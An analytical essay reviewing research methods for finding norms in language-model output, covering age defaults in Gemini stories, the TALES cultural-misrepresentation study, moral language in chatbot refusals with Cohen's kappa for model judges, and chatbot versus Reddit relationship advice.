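Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a set of similar ones is equivalent to by dividing the sample size by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1). *n* is the average number of outputs in a group, and ρ measures how alike they are, with 1 meaning identical. If the three repeats of each prompt were identical, the design effect would be 3, and the 396 stories would be equivalent to only 132 independent ones. Even slight similarity matters when groups are large. In *The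 Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, ρ was only 0.171, but each prompt had about 25 responses, so the 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

Sojib and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics by averaging the three repeats or keeping them together. However, Arthur also recurs across different prompts, in stories about banking, careers and community events, so the 22 subjects are not 22 separate views of how Gemini's stories portray old age. For claims about models in general, the study has three observations, one for each model. The shift from peers to younger helpers deserves more trust than the gap in problem-solving because it appears in all three models rather than one.

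Asking Gemini to avoid the name Arthur would probably not help much. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, new ones took their place, and Gemma, another Google model, named 44 characters Hemlock. They also report that stories became more alike, regardless of the names, when the models weren't given a set of images to incorporate. Giving Arthur another name would probably not change much else about his life.

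### Whether a default character shows a norm

When the prompt asked for a story about "a person" without giving an age, the protagonists' median age was 30, compared with 23 in the stories for younger adults and 72 in those for older adults. Only 6% were between 40 and 59, and 15 protagonists were 60 or over, all from Gemini. The coder estimated most of these ages, but the median was also 30 in the stories that stated an age.

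Sojib and colleagues checked this with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. On every subject except current politics, 21 of the 22, the stories for "a person" were closer to those for younger adults than to those for older adults. The researchers note that the embedding model belongs to the Gemini family and may share its biases. The comparison also had no middle-aged condition, so even a story about a 45-year-old had to be matched to younger or older adults. The estimated ages are therefore better evidence that midlife is missing.

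The researchers conclude that young adulthood is the assumed norm, but whether a default is skewed depends on what it is compared with. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, call this the missing-target problem. They asked six models for a character who is a CEO in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of the population, and the outputs alone don't show which comparison is right. The same problem applies to age. A median age of 26 in stories about career growth may be reasonable, since careers grow fastest early on, but a young default is harder to justify in stories about rising prices, which affect adults of every age.

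A human baseline would show whether people have the same default. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a story about a talking animal of unstated gender. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. When about 1,300 people continued a nearly identical story, the figures were 39.9% and 13.4%. People also favored male animals, but they wrote female ones far more often than the models did. The participants were readers of a data journalism site, so they don't represent everyone, but the comparison still distinguishes a habit people share from one that is stronger in models. Sojib and colleagues have no such baseline, and people asked for a story about debt repayment might also write about a 30-year-old.

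The default may also depend on the task. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compared models' responses to social scenarios with and without demographic details. For most models, specifying a middle-aged person changed the response least, which suggests that middle age was the default. The absence of middle age from Sojib's stories could therefore be specific to the fiction these models produce.

Repetition alone doesn't show a norm either. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using requests as simple as "Write a story", and 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse". That doesn't mean the stories treat lighthouse-keeping as the proper way to live. The pattern also did not simply mirror the training data. In the one model whose training data they could examine, only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories from the later stages of training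 contained any of the 11 most typical words, such as "lighthouse" and "Elias". A default can therefore come from a small part of the training data without reflecting a common human assumption.

Some of the stories present departures from the default for age as needing an explanation, but none presents the lack of a lighthouse that way. Margaret is ambitious "despite" her age, which shows that the text treats an ambitious older woman as an exception. The characters' ages alone show just who usually appears. The fifth theme is therefore important to the claim about norms, even though it rests on a handful of quotations.

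## Stories about a culture, judged by people who belong to it

The sentence about Margaret was fairly easy to code because most readers already know the stereotype behind it. A coder who doesn't know a culture can't rely on that kind of knowledge. In one generated story, an Indian couple wake their guest Alex for prayers, and he follows them into the family's prayer room. An Indian annotator objected that people don't go straight into that room, or take a guest there, without cleansing first, but to an outsider the scene looks like hospitality.

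*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,925 annotations of this kind from people who knew the places and languages in the stories. The study looked for misrepresentation, or passages that get a culture wrong, which overlaps only partly with the norms a text takes for granted.

### Where the categories came from

The researchers developed the categories from the responses of 24 people at an Indian academic institution. Nine met in three regional groups and 15 worked individually. Each read at least three English stories that GPT-4 had written about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in their part of the country, and marked whatever seemed wrong. Two of the researchers and an outside colleague independently open-coded the passages from the individual sessions, and the first author also coded the group discussions. In weekly meetings, they grouped 18 codes into seven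 categories.

| Category | What the story contained | A reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | All Pune is decorated for one wedding | "How rich is the person?" |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian home | Many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | A meal includes "Kolkata fish curry" | The phrase names no particular dish |
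| Factual error | The desert starts at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt is called "Phuphaji" | The word means an uncle |
| Logical error | A temple priest is called Father Thomas | A priest of that name belongs in a church |

Bhagat and colleagues cite Braun and Clarke to justify not calculating agreement, but they still discussed their differences until the team agreed, which reflexive analysis doesn't require. As with the coding meetings that Halpin criticises, the finished list doesn't show whether anyone gave in to the others. The readers were a narrow group, with an average age of about 24 and 17 men among them. Older readers might have objected to other things.

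### 540 stories and 108 annotators

For the main study, the team wrote 12 prompts based on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's model of culture as a set of layers. Four prompts are about symbols such as food and everyday objects, one is about heroes, four are about rituals and three are about values. The prompts about values contain a conflict. In one, a young person is torn between "a traditional cultural value and their personal desire", and in another, the elders' belief or tradition is set against "a modern, logical method". If a coder found tradition opposed to reason in these stories, the theme would come from the prompt.

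GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Aya 32B wrote the stories, each about 1,000 words long, in English and 13 Indian languages. All six models are now well over a year old. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, helped the team contract 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. The annotators were native to the regions and languages they judged, and the lab had tested their language skills in several rounds of interviews.

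The annotators attended an hour-long training session on the categories, received written guidelines with one or two examples of each, and answered comprehension questions. Each annotator then read five stories, written by five of the six models and set in a place the annotator knew. They highlighted passages, chose a category for each and explained the choice in a comment.

This kind of training also passes on judgments. The guidelines use the sentence about filter coffee, which one reader had objected to in the first stage, as an example of a cliché. That reader's opinion became part of the standard for 108 others, some of whom might have found the coffee unremarkable. The guidelines also invited comments on anything that seemed weird or out of place, so readers needed little reason to mark a passage.

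Annotators marked at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.42 per story. These figures include mistakes in grammar, spelling and plot. In English, cultural inaccuracies averaged 0.8 per story. The languages with the least text available for training models had about four times as many misrepresentations per story as English, but most of the increase came from linguistic errors, and cultural inaccuracies averaged only 0.4. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of how many stories misrepresent a culture in the ordinary sense.

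A story can also contain few mistakes because it contains little cultural detail. Llama's stories had the fewest misrepresentations, 3.5 on average, but also the fewest references to things such as local food, dress and customs, about 46 per story compared with 87 for Gemini. Readers rated how relatable each story was from 1 to 5, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the number of misrepresentations (−0.27).

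Only one annotator read each story, so the main results have no agreement figure. The comparison between models is still reasonably fair, because a strict annotator would have marked more passages for all five. But annotators judged only their own region, so differences between places could reflect how strict the annotators were, as could differences between the subjects that Sojib's team divided up. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation each than stories set in cities of over a million.

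Agreement figures exist only for a later stage, in which GPT-4.1 turned the marked passages into quiz questions about culture and people checked the questions. When two people checked the same question, they agreed 85.2% of the time on whether it was valid, but 68.5% on whether it had a single correct answer. Neither figure is corrected for chance.

### What an insider sees in a floor drawing

One of these questions came from a story about a kolam, a South Indian floor drawing. According to the story, the drawing showed the skill of "the woman of the house", and "A complex kolam meant she was educated, artistic." An annotator marked the passage as a cliché and commented that it was inappropriate to compare women's education with kolam.

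Many outsiders would miss the problem, because the sentence reads like a helpful explanation of a local custom. The annotator's comment is too short to show which kind of objection was meant. It may be a factual objection that an elaborate drawing is no evidence of schooling, or a value judgment that the comparison demeans educated women.

The comment also doesn't challenge the assumption that the drawing is the woman's job and that visitors may judge her by it. Women do traditionally draw kolams, so an insider could easily take this for granted, while an outsider might notice it first. The annotators were also asked to find misrepresentations, and a norm that a story reproduces accurately isn't one. The quiz question, for example, asks which of two sentences presents a cliché, "Kolam showed the skill of the woman" or "A complex kolam meant the woman was educated". Anyone who gives the expected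 answer has to accept the first sentence as unobjectionable.

*TALES* is therefore good at finding norms that models invent or attribute to the wrong people, but poor at finding norms that models reproduce faithfully. A study of the norms assumed in generated text needs to find both kinds. It could also ask annotators what a person has to do in each story to be considered good or respectable.

Insiders also judge stories by their own norms. In another story, a teenager called Sana spends hours meditating and reflecting on her life, and an annotator considered this unlikely for someone her age. The comment is better evidence of what the annotator expects of teenagers than of any error in the story.

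For this reason some researchers publish a statement of their standpoint. Bhagat and colleagues explain that they all live in India or have lived there for long periods, and that they all trained as computer scientists. This is useful, but it leaves out their regions, religions, castes and genders, although they argue that India should not be treated as a single culture. Their table of annotators gives age, gender, region and size of town, but not religion. An annotator can be an outsider to some of the weddings in their own town, so knowing their religion would help readers interpret comments about temples and prayer rooms.

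### Scoring stories in pairs

In a different design, researchers fix the questions before anyone starts reading. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for short bedtime stories for a daughter or a son, varying the narrator and the family's country of origin, and kept 62,873 of them. Most of their analysis counts words from existing dictionaries, but three people read 50 matched pairs of stories in full. Both stories in a pair came from the same model, and their prompts differed only in the child's gender.

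The readers compared each pair on five dimensions: agency and assertiveness, communion and warmth, ability and problem solving, work and career, and family and domestic life. A score of −2 meant the first story showed much more of the quality, +2 meant the second did, and 0 meant the two were about equal or neither showed it.

The paired scale has an advantage over free coding because readers judge each story against the other. In free coding, a coder who reads only the daughter's story has to decide how much kindness deserves a label, and may never think to look for kindness in the son's. If a code is missing, the quality may be absent or the coder may have overlooked it. On the paired scale, every reader answers the same question about both stories, so they have at least considered the quality.

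Fixed scores also make agreement easy to measure. Muthukumarana and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and suits ordered scores from three readers. Alpha was between 0.76 and 0.80 for four of the dimensions. For work and career it was 0.85, but that figure is based on only 13 pairs.

This is good agreement, but it supports the scoring scheme more than it supports the study's main finding, which comes from dictionary-based word counts. Words for agency were 8.5% more frequent in the sons' stories, and words for communion were 6.7% less frequent. The readers' scores correlated fairly well with the word counts for communion (0.67), but hardly at all for agency (0.25), family (0.12) or ability (0.04). Muthukumarana and colleagues report how closely the readers agreed but not whether they found more agency in the stories for sons, so the claim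 about agency still depends on the word counts.

The scale also can't capture anything outside its five dimensions. If the kolam passage had appeared in one of these stories, readers would probably have scored it for domestic emphasis and perhaps for ability, but they couldn't have recorded the idea that a floor drawing proves a woman's education. *TALES* gave its annotators a comment box and an "Other" category for anything unexpected.

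Comparing two stories does not show what they have in common. Suppose the daughter and the son both learn that good children obey their grandparents. The readers would score the pair close to zero, so the score would not reflect the most prominent norm in both stories. A paired scale is best for testing a suspected difference, while open coding is better for finding differences to test.

The three readers were all native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with a background in engineering. They judged stories for families from 35 countries, so they were outsiders to the culture of most of the stories. A boy who quietly does as his father asks could be read as showing warmth or a lack of agency. Three grandparents from another country might agree with one another just as well but give different scores.

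### When several analysts read the same text

*The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (Armstrong, 1997) tested how far analysts differ by asking six researchers to identify the themes in the same focus group transcript. They agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

Later work has mostly found the same pattern. Lakens (2026) describes a study by Makel and colleagues in which two teams independently analysed the same open-ended answers about questionable research practices and arrived at largely the same themes. Lakens also admits never having thought to check a colleague's interview analysis this way.

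The largest of these tests suggests that some of the agreement comes from the research questions that coders are given. In *Different Researchers, Different Results?* (Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues, 2023), 65 students and seven researchers, mostly in pairs, coded interviews or short survey answers about computer security advice. In the interview part, most of the 16 groups included the main concepts of effectiveness, realism and trust in their final diagrams, but all three were in the research questions they had received. The more specific concepts, which the groups had to find for themselves, varied widely. Median agreement within groups, corrected for chance, was 0.41 for the interviews and 0.70 for the simpler survey answers.

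In *Desert island data* (Dean, Furness and colleagues, 2017), six researchers each analysed three radio interviews with British comedians from working-class families. They were given no research question and almost no instruction beyond "analyse these transcripts". Several of them independently noticed the comedians' unease about their success, so agreement on themes doesn't depend entirely on giving researchers the same question.

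The framing differed much more. One analyst explained the unease through a sociological theory of class, while another linked it to being a middle-aged man. A third focused on how the presenter introduced her guests. A media specialist treated the whole programme as a ritual that confirms people as celebrities, which had not occurred to a psychologist on the team who was "looking at the person". These readings don't contradict each other, and the team thought a combined analysis would be richer than any one of them.

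Stable broad themes are less reassuring in a study of norms than they are for most purposes, because the norm often lies in how a story is framed. Six readers of the kolam story would probably all notice that it is about women and housework, but they might disagree about whether it honours a craft, ranks women by their housekeeping or presents South India as a tourist would like to see it. A team that reports only what all six found could end up with "women's domestic work", which is a topic rather than a value judgment.

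Adding analysts doesn't help reveal an assumption they all share. Dean and colleagues note that the six researchers, the three comedians and the presenter were all white, and admit that they did not "see" race in the material. Each researcher had written a reflection on why they read the interviews as they did, and none mentioned race. A statement of standpoint has the same limitation, because researchers can include only the characteristics they already consider relevant.

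### When disagreement is an error

Disagreement between annotators can mean that one of them is mistaken, depending on what they disagree about. One story in *TALES* places a statue of the Manipuri soldier Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, and the annotator objected that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial. If a second annotator had accepted the story's location, one of them would have been wrong, and anyone could have checked which.

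One reader objected that the Kashi Yatra, a wedding ritual in which the groom pretends to renounce the world, "is not a ritual in our culture". A neighbour from another community might recognise it from a family wedding. Both could be right. Their disagreement would show that the story had treated one group's custom as that of a whole region, and a majority vote would remove this information.

Disagreement about the kolam would be partly a matter of values, so no reference book could resolve it, but recording who objected would still be useful. If younger women rejected the passage and older men accepted it, the researchers would learn whose norm the story reproduces. If opinions followed no such pattern and the same people changed their minds on a second reading, the disagreement would more likely come from an unclear category or a tired annotator.

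*TALES* can't separate these cases, because only one person read each story. This let it cover 71 places. With the same number of readings, the team could have had five people read each of 108 stories, but would have covered far fewer places.

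## Moral language in refusals, and how agreement between coders is measured

Refusals are shorter and more uniform than stories, so coders should find it easier to agree about them. A chatbot that declines a request may say only that it can't help, or it may tell the user that the request is wrong. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a codebook for such differences and had a language model apply it to 3,200 answers. Two people also tested the codebook on 100 of the answers and agreed almost perfectly.

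### Building a codebook in rounds

Li and colleagues began with pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do with words in particular situations. In this field, a refusal counts as a threat to the other person's "face", the self-image they want others to respect. People often soften the threat with an apology, a hedge or an explanation, while open criticism makes it worse. Li and colleagues took their first codes from these ideas, so the coding started out deductive.

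The researchers then ran three pilot rounds, each with 20 to 25 requests and their answers. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and revised the codes. Disagreement at this stage often exposes a vague definition, and coding the next batch of texts shows whether the new wording works. In *Placement educators’ perspectives of international social work students’ sociopragmatic communication skills*, coders agreed on 55% to 75% of 20 quotations in the first round, depending on the level of coding, and on 84% to 90% in the second. They reached 100% after discussion both times, so only the scores from before discussion are informative. With 20 quotations, a rise from 75% to 85% is a difference of only two.

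Li's finished codebook has three layers. The first records whether an answer complies fully, partly or not at all. Coders go by what the answer delivers, so an answer that announces a refusal and then supplies the material counts as compliance. For answers that don't comply, the second layer records the main reason given: the model's rules, a lack of ability, the wrongness of the act, or none. The third layer covers wording. Coders mark each refusal as explicit or implicit and note any of 11 features it has, such as an apology or an offer of other help.

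Four of the codes involve value judgments.

| Code | When it applies | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based rationale | The answer declines because the act is harmful, improper, coercive or illegal | The answer cites only the model's own rules |
| Negative stance | The answer calls the request or its purpose wrong, for example "inappropriate" | The answer merely names the type of content |
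| Normative suggestion | The answer proposes another action and presents it as better than the one requested | The answer offers other help without the comparison |
| Statement of principle | The answer states a general maxim, such as "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect" | The moral point is specific to the request |

Coders had to leave out a wording feature whenever they were unsure. This rule probably lowers the counts, and it may raise agreement, because two unsure coders will both leave the feature out.

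### "I am not allowed to" and "this is wrong"

A refusal such as "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that" attributes the limit to a rule without defending the rule, and a user could accept the refusal while thinking the rule silly. "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical" states a moral judgment as the speaker's own. Li and colleagues code policy-based and ethics-based refusals separately because the former place responsibility on an outside authority and the latter on the user's request. They suggest that the reason given may affect whether users reconsider, lose trust or rephrase the request, but they did not test this with users.

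The distinction is in how refusals are worded, not in what causes them. Companies base their rules partly on ethics and train models to follow those rules, so the same training may produce both kinds of refusal.

When an answer gives several reasons, coders choose the one closest to the words of refusal, or the first one if there are no such words. The researchers gave the model judge 25 coded examples as a guide. In one, the reply to a sexual question first mentions how the AI was designed and then calls such questions inappropriate. They coded it as policy-based, with negative stance as an added feature. The rule makes it easier for two coders to reach the same label, but another team could reasonably have chosen the most forceful reason instead.

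The ethics code is also broad. It includes refusals on grounds of illegality, although "that would be against the law" may be a warning about consequences rather than a moral judgment. The code also doesn't record which norm a refusal is based on. In another example from the guide, a model declines to write a post in favour of legal abortion, calling the subject "complex and sensitive". This refusal gets the same ethics code as a refusal to help steal passwords, although far more people would dispute the norm behind the abortion refusal. To identify the norms, a researcher would have to open-code the ethics-based refusals for what each one presents as wrong.

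### How often a refusal judges the request

The 200 requests came from a refusal benchmark and from logs of real conversations, and covered 14 categories of harm. Li and colleagues sent them to 12 models. They ran four of these both with and without a reasoning mode and counted each version separately, for a total of 16. The newest models date from early 2026 and already have successors. GPT-5.5 then coded the answers.

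The models declined in 77% of cases and complied at least partly in 21%, and filters blocked most of the rest. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of the 2,461 refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited policy in 6% and cited a lack of ability in 1%.

The 70% slightly overstates how often the models condemned the request. Negative stance measures this more directly, and its average across models, weighted by each model's number of refusals, is about 62%. The same calculation gives about 36% for normative suggestions and 6% for statements of principle.

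| Model (without reasoning mode) | Ethics-based rationale | Negative stance | Normative suggestion | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 61% | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 89% | 88% | 54% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | 29% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 91% | 44% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
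| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 72% | 48% | 61% |

At least 26% of GPT-5.3's refusals gave an ethical reason without calling the request wrong. Some of Gemini's refusals condemned the request but gave a main reason that wasn't ethical, or none. GPT-4o and the two Llama models, which are older than most of the others, usually declined in a fixed sentence with no reason. Without those three, the share of refusals with a negative stance rises from 62% to about 76%.

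OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0% to 4%. Li and colleagues ask whether the companies intended this loss of politeness. But GPT-4o's apologies were mostly part of its stock refusal sentence, so their disappearance may reflect the end of a template more than a colder attitude.

Refusals also varied with the type of request. Models declined about 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Refusals in the suicide and self-harm category expressed the most sympathy and regret, but about 40% of them had a negative stance. The researchers find this worrying because people in distress may already feel ashamed and clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

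That concern is reasonable, but the code also includes statements that are not clearly moral. The guide codes one example as negative stance because the answer calls self-harm "a destructive behavior", which a doctor might say as a health warning. Some of the 40% may be such warnings. The category also contains only 15 requests, and the examples include both personal questions and impersonal requests for instructions. A judgmental answer would probably do more harm to someone asking about themselves, so separate rates for the two types of request would be useful.

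The sympathy code has the opposite problem. In refusals about sexual and violent crimes, it sometimes covered advice to seek help for the user's supposed urges. Li and colleagues realised on closer reading that such advice can itself imply that the user is mentally ill or morally deficient. Like the praise for Margaret's eagerness "despite her age", the advice is kindly worded but rests on an unkind assumption. From the counts alone, the models would have seemed to be comforting people who asked about serious crimes.

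The overall pattern was similar when the researchers collected new answers in August from 13 of the 16 model configurations. They used 262 requests, 138 of them from the original set. The rates of the wording features differed from the original rates by an average of only 3.4 percentage points.

It is less clear that models moralise more than people would. Li and colleagues have no human baseline for these 200 requests, so they compare their results with linguistic research on how people refuse, much of which concerns ordinary requests and invitations. Someone who turns down a dinner invitation will probably apologise, but the same person might well condemn a request to help with a crime.

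### Correcting agreement for chance

All these rates depend on how well GPT-5.5 applied the codes. Li and colleagues compared its labels with the final human labels for the 100 test answers, 77 of which were refusals. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when a code is rare. If two coders each apply a code to one answer in twenty, picked at random, they will still agree on about 90% of answers, because both usually leave the code out.

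Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

To find Aₑ for a code that is either present or absent, multiply the two coders' rates of using it, multiply their rates of leaving it out, and add the results. If those rates are not available, the formula can be rearranged to recover Aₑ from the published scores:

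Aₑ = (Aₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

"Explanatory preface" means a substantive lead-in before the words of refusal. GPT-5.5 matched the human label for this code on 74 of 77 answers, or 96.1%, but kappa was only 0.552. Chance agreement, which is what random labelling at the same rates would produce, was therefore (0.961 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552), or about 91%. GPT-5.5 improved on chance by about five percentage points out of a possible nine.

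For normative suggestion, the judge matched the human label on 62 answers, or 80.5%, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.585. The code appeared fairly often in both sets of labels, so chance agreement was only (0.805 − 0.585) / (1 − 0.585), or about 0.53. The judge's agreement with the human labels exceeded chance by about 27 of a possible 47 percentage points.

| Code | Judge and human labels agree | Kappa | Implied chance agreement | Kappa between the two human coders |
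|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory preface | 96.1% | 0.552 | 0.91 | 1.000 |
| Normative suggestion | 80.5% | 0.585 | 0.53 | 1.000 |
| Executed alternative (other help actually given) | 83.1% | 0.605 | 0.57 | 0.959 |
| Statement of principle | 96.1% | 0.648 | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| Negative stance | 90.9% | 0.791 | 0.57 | 0.970 |
| Hedge | 100% | undefined | 1.00 | undefined |

Neither the judge nor the human coders found any hedges, so observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The 100% agreement doesn't show that the judge would recognise a hedge, because the test contained none. This slightly weakens the finding that no model hedged in any of the 2,461 refusals. Still, the judge's guide examples included a hedge, and hedges are probably easier to spot than implied judgments.

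### Rare codes

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows that when a code is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one coder's uses of the code that the other coder also marked. The scores for explanatory preface are consistent with the judge's labels and the human labels agreeing on two prefaces and differing on three answers. In that case, the 72 answers with no preface in either set of labels contribute almost nothing to kappa.

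A judge can be right 96% of the time and still miss every preface. Li and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which missed both of the prefaces in its set of 72 refusals and marked one where the human coders had found none. It still agreed with them on 69 of the 72 answers, or 96%, the same rate as the previous judge. Its kappa was −0.019, which describes its ability to find prefaces much better than the 96% does.

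Some researchers avoid kappa when nearly all labels are the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for this reason and reports other measures, including PABAK, which sets chance agreement at one half for two categories. On that measure, Opus would score 0.92 for prefaces without finding any of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected scores, which seems better because readers can see when the two differ. The best option would be to publish how often each coder used the code and how often they used it on the same answer.

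Rare codes matter for the study of norms, because an assumption may be revealing even if it appears in only a few texts. Even a large test set chosen at random may contain too few examples of a rare code to show whether anyone can recognise it. Researchers could add likely cases to the test set, as long as they don't use that set to estimate how common the code is.

### The codes that the model judge handled worst

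Among the value-laden codes, GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human coders most often on normative suggestion, in 15 of 77 answers. The published scores suggest that the human coders marked 22 normative suggestions and GPT-5.5 marked 33, with 20 in common. GPT-5.5 therefore found nearly all the cases that people had marked but added about 13 more. If it overcounted at the same rate across the full data set, the overall rate of 36% should be closer to 24%.

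Opus 4.8 made the opposite mistake. It found only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions in its set, with a kappa of 0.237. In all 14 cases it missed, it noted that the answer offered or gave other help, but it didn't mark the implied value judgment that this alternative was better than what the user wanted. The two judges differed most on this value judgment, which is the part most relevant to a study of norms.

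The scores for "statement of principle" are less stable. GPT-5.5 scored 0.648, Opus 1.000, and GPT-5.3, another candidate judge, −0.033. The code is so rare that a few labels can produce differences this large, so these scores are not a sound basis for ranking the judges. The result for negative stance is more reassuring. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human labels on seven answers, but its errors seem to have gone about equally in both directions, so the overall rate of 62% is probably close to what the two human coders would have found.

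Conventions differ on whether a kappa of 0.585 is good enough. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives two common scales, and 0.585 is moderate on both. Artstein and Poesio report a stricter tradition, in which 0.8 is good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. They describe the choice of an adequate level as "little more than a black art". For normative suggestion, the direction of the errors is more useful than any of these scales, because it shows that the published rate is probably too high.

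### Near-perfect agreement between two authors

The two human coders did much better than the models. Working independently, they reached a kappa of 1.000 on what the answers did and on the reasons for refusing, and an average kappa of 0.953 on wording. They agreed about normative suggestion in all 77 refusals, a category on which the two models did poorly.

One explanation is that people are better than these models at recognising an implied comparison. Another is that both coders helped write the study and may have developed a shared understanding that the codebook doesn't fully convey. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research, which makes it hard for others to reproduce their results from the instructions alone. They cite a recommendation to use at least three coders, selected by stated criteria. *Inter coder agreement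 in qualitative coding* distinguishes internal reliability, which holds only within the team that wrote the codebook, from external reliability, and argues that using statistics only to measure internal reliability can create an illusion of rigor.

Stock sentences may also have inflated the scores. GPT-4o's 144 coded template refusals were 72% identical, and the 77 refusals probably include several such templates because the researchers sampled the test answers to cover different models.

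The scores still show that two people can apply a shared set of rules consistently, including rules about moral language. It is unknown whether strangers could do so with only the codebook. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason for doubt. Four people independently assigned reasons to 501 refusals, and chance-corrected agreement between pairs ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. All four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Their task was harder than that of Li's coders because they had more categories, an answer could belong to several, and the researchers had deliberately chosen unusual refusals. Many of the refusals also gave no clear reason, whereas Li's coders could mark such answers as having none.

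### When coders agree on the wrong rule

Agreement is also different from validity, which is whether a code captures what it is supposed to capture. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that people in medical statistics often use "validity" for agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between raters. By that usage, comparing GPT-5.5 with the human labels tests validity. But the gold standard here is the judgment of two authors, so a high score only shows that the model can reproduce their reading.

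Von Recum and colleagues noticed that many refusals appeal to ethics, mostly alongside other reasons, but they left ethics out of their codebook because it overlapped too much with the other categories. In Li's study, ethics is the main reason in 70% of refusals. The two teams examined different models and requests, but even with the same texts, their codebooks would have led to very different conclusions about how moral the reasons were. We couldn't tell from perfect agreement within each team which codebook was better.

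Whether to use a separate ethics category depends on the purpose of the coding. A company that wants to know which kinds of request its model declines may gain little from one. Li and colleagues need one because they study how refusals position the user, but their claim that moral language threatens the user's face also needs evidence from users. Researchers could show people refusals with and without negative stance and ask whether they felt judged. If a plain "I can't help with that" made people feel just as judged, the code would still identify moral wording reliably, but it would be a poor measure of the harm the study attributes to that wording.

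## Relationship advice compared with the advice of a human community

When a chatbot suggests "an open conversation" with a difficult partner, the advice implies that the relationship is worth repairing and that the person asking should do the repair work. These assumptions can pass for common sense, and they are easier to see beside a reply that tells the same person to leave. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares advice from four language models with the top-voted human reply to each of 11,565 posts on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum.

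The posts date from October 2025 to January 2026. For each one, van Nuenen used the highest-scoring comment that had at least 200 characters and a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 5 or more. The models were Ministral 8B, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and DeepSeek v3.2, which are cheap to run and less capable than the leading models of the time. They received only the text of the post, with no instruction to interpret it or give advice, so the style of the replies was largely their default.

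The main claim is that models recognise harm but don't give the person permission to act on it. In one post, a woman's husband monitors her phone and times her trips to the grocery store. The top comment calls this controlling behaviour and tells her to start "making an exit plan". GPT-4.1-nano's reply describes her frustration as understandable but treats the relationship as the problem, suggesting a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

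### A baseline with strong opinions

The forum suits this purpose because its norms are strong. According to van Nuenen, its voters reward bluntness, certainty and advice to leave, which makes departures from those norms easy to measure. These norms also make the top comment a poor sample of human advice, since a sister or a colleague would probably be more careful. The study therefore uses the forum as a baseline for measuring difference, not as a standard of good advice.

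The comparison also exposes the forum's assumptions. A stranger who writes "leave" after reading one side of a quarrel assumes that the account is fair and that the poster has money and somewhere to live. Regular readers might never notice this, because the other top commenters make the same assumptions.

### Counting words instead of coding

A program, rather than a person, coded the 11,565 pairs by counting words and phrases from fixed lists. Van Nuenen preferred this to a model judge because using one language model to assess others risks circularity.

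| Measure | What the program compares | Reddit | Range of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty ratio | "Definitely", "never" and similar words, as a share of these plus hedges such as "maybe" | 0.42 | 0.15–0.28 |
| Modal ratio | "Should", "must" and similar words, as a share of these plus "might", "can" and others | 0.40 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Leave ratio | "Leave", "break up" and similar words, as a share of these plus "stay", "communicate" and others | 0.58 | 0.20–0.40 |
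| Therapeutic language | "Boundaries", "healing", "therapy" and others, per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 2.4 | 4.7–11.0 |
| Action to validation | Phrases that permit action, relative to phrases that affirm or console | 5:1 | 0.2:1–0.4:1 |

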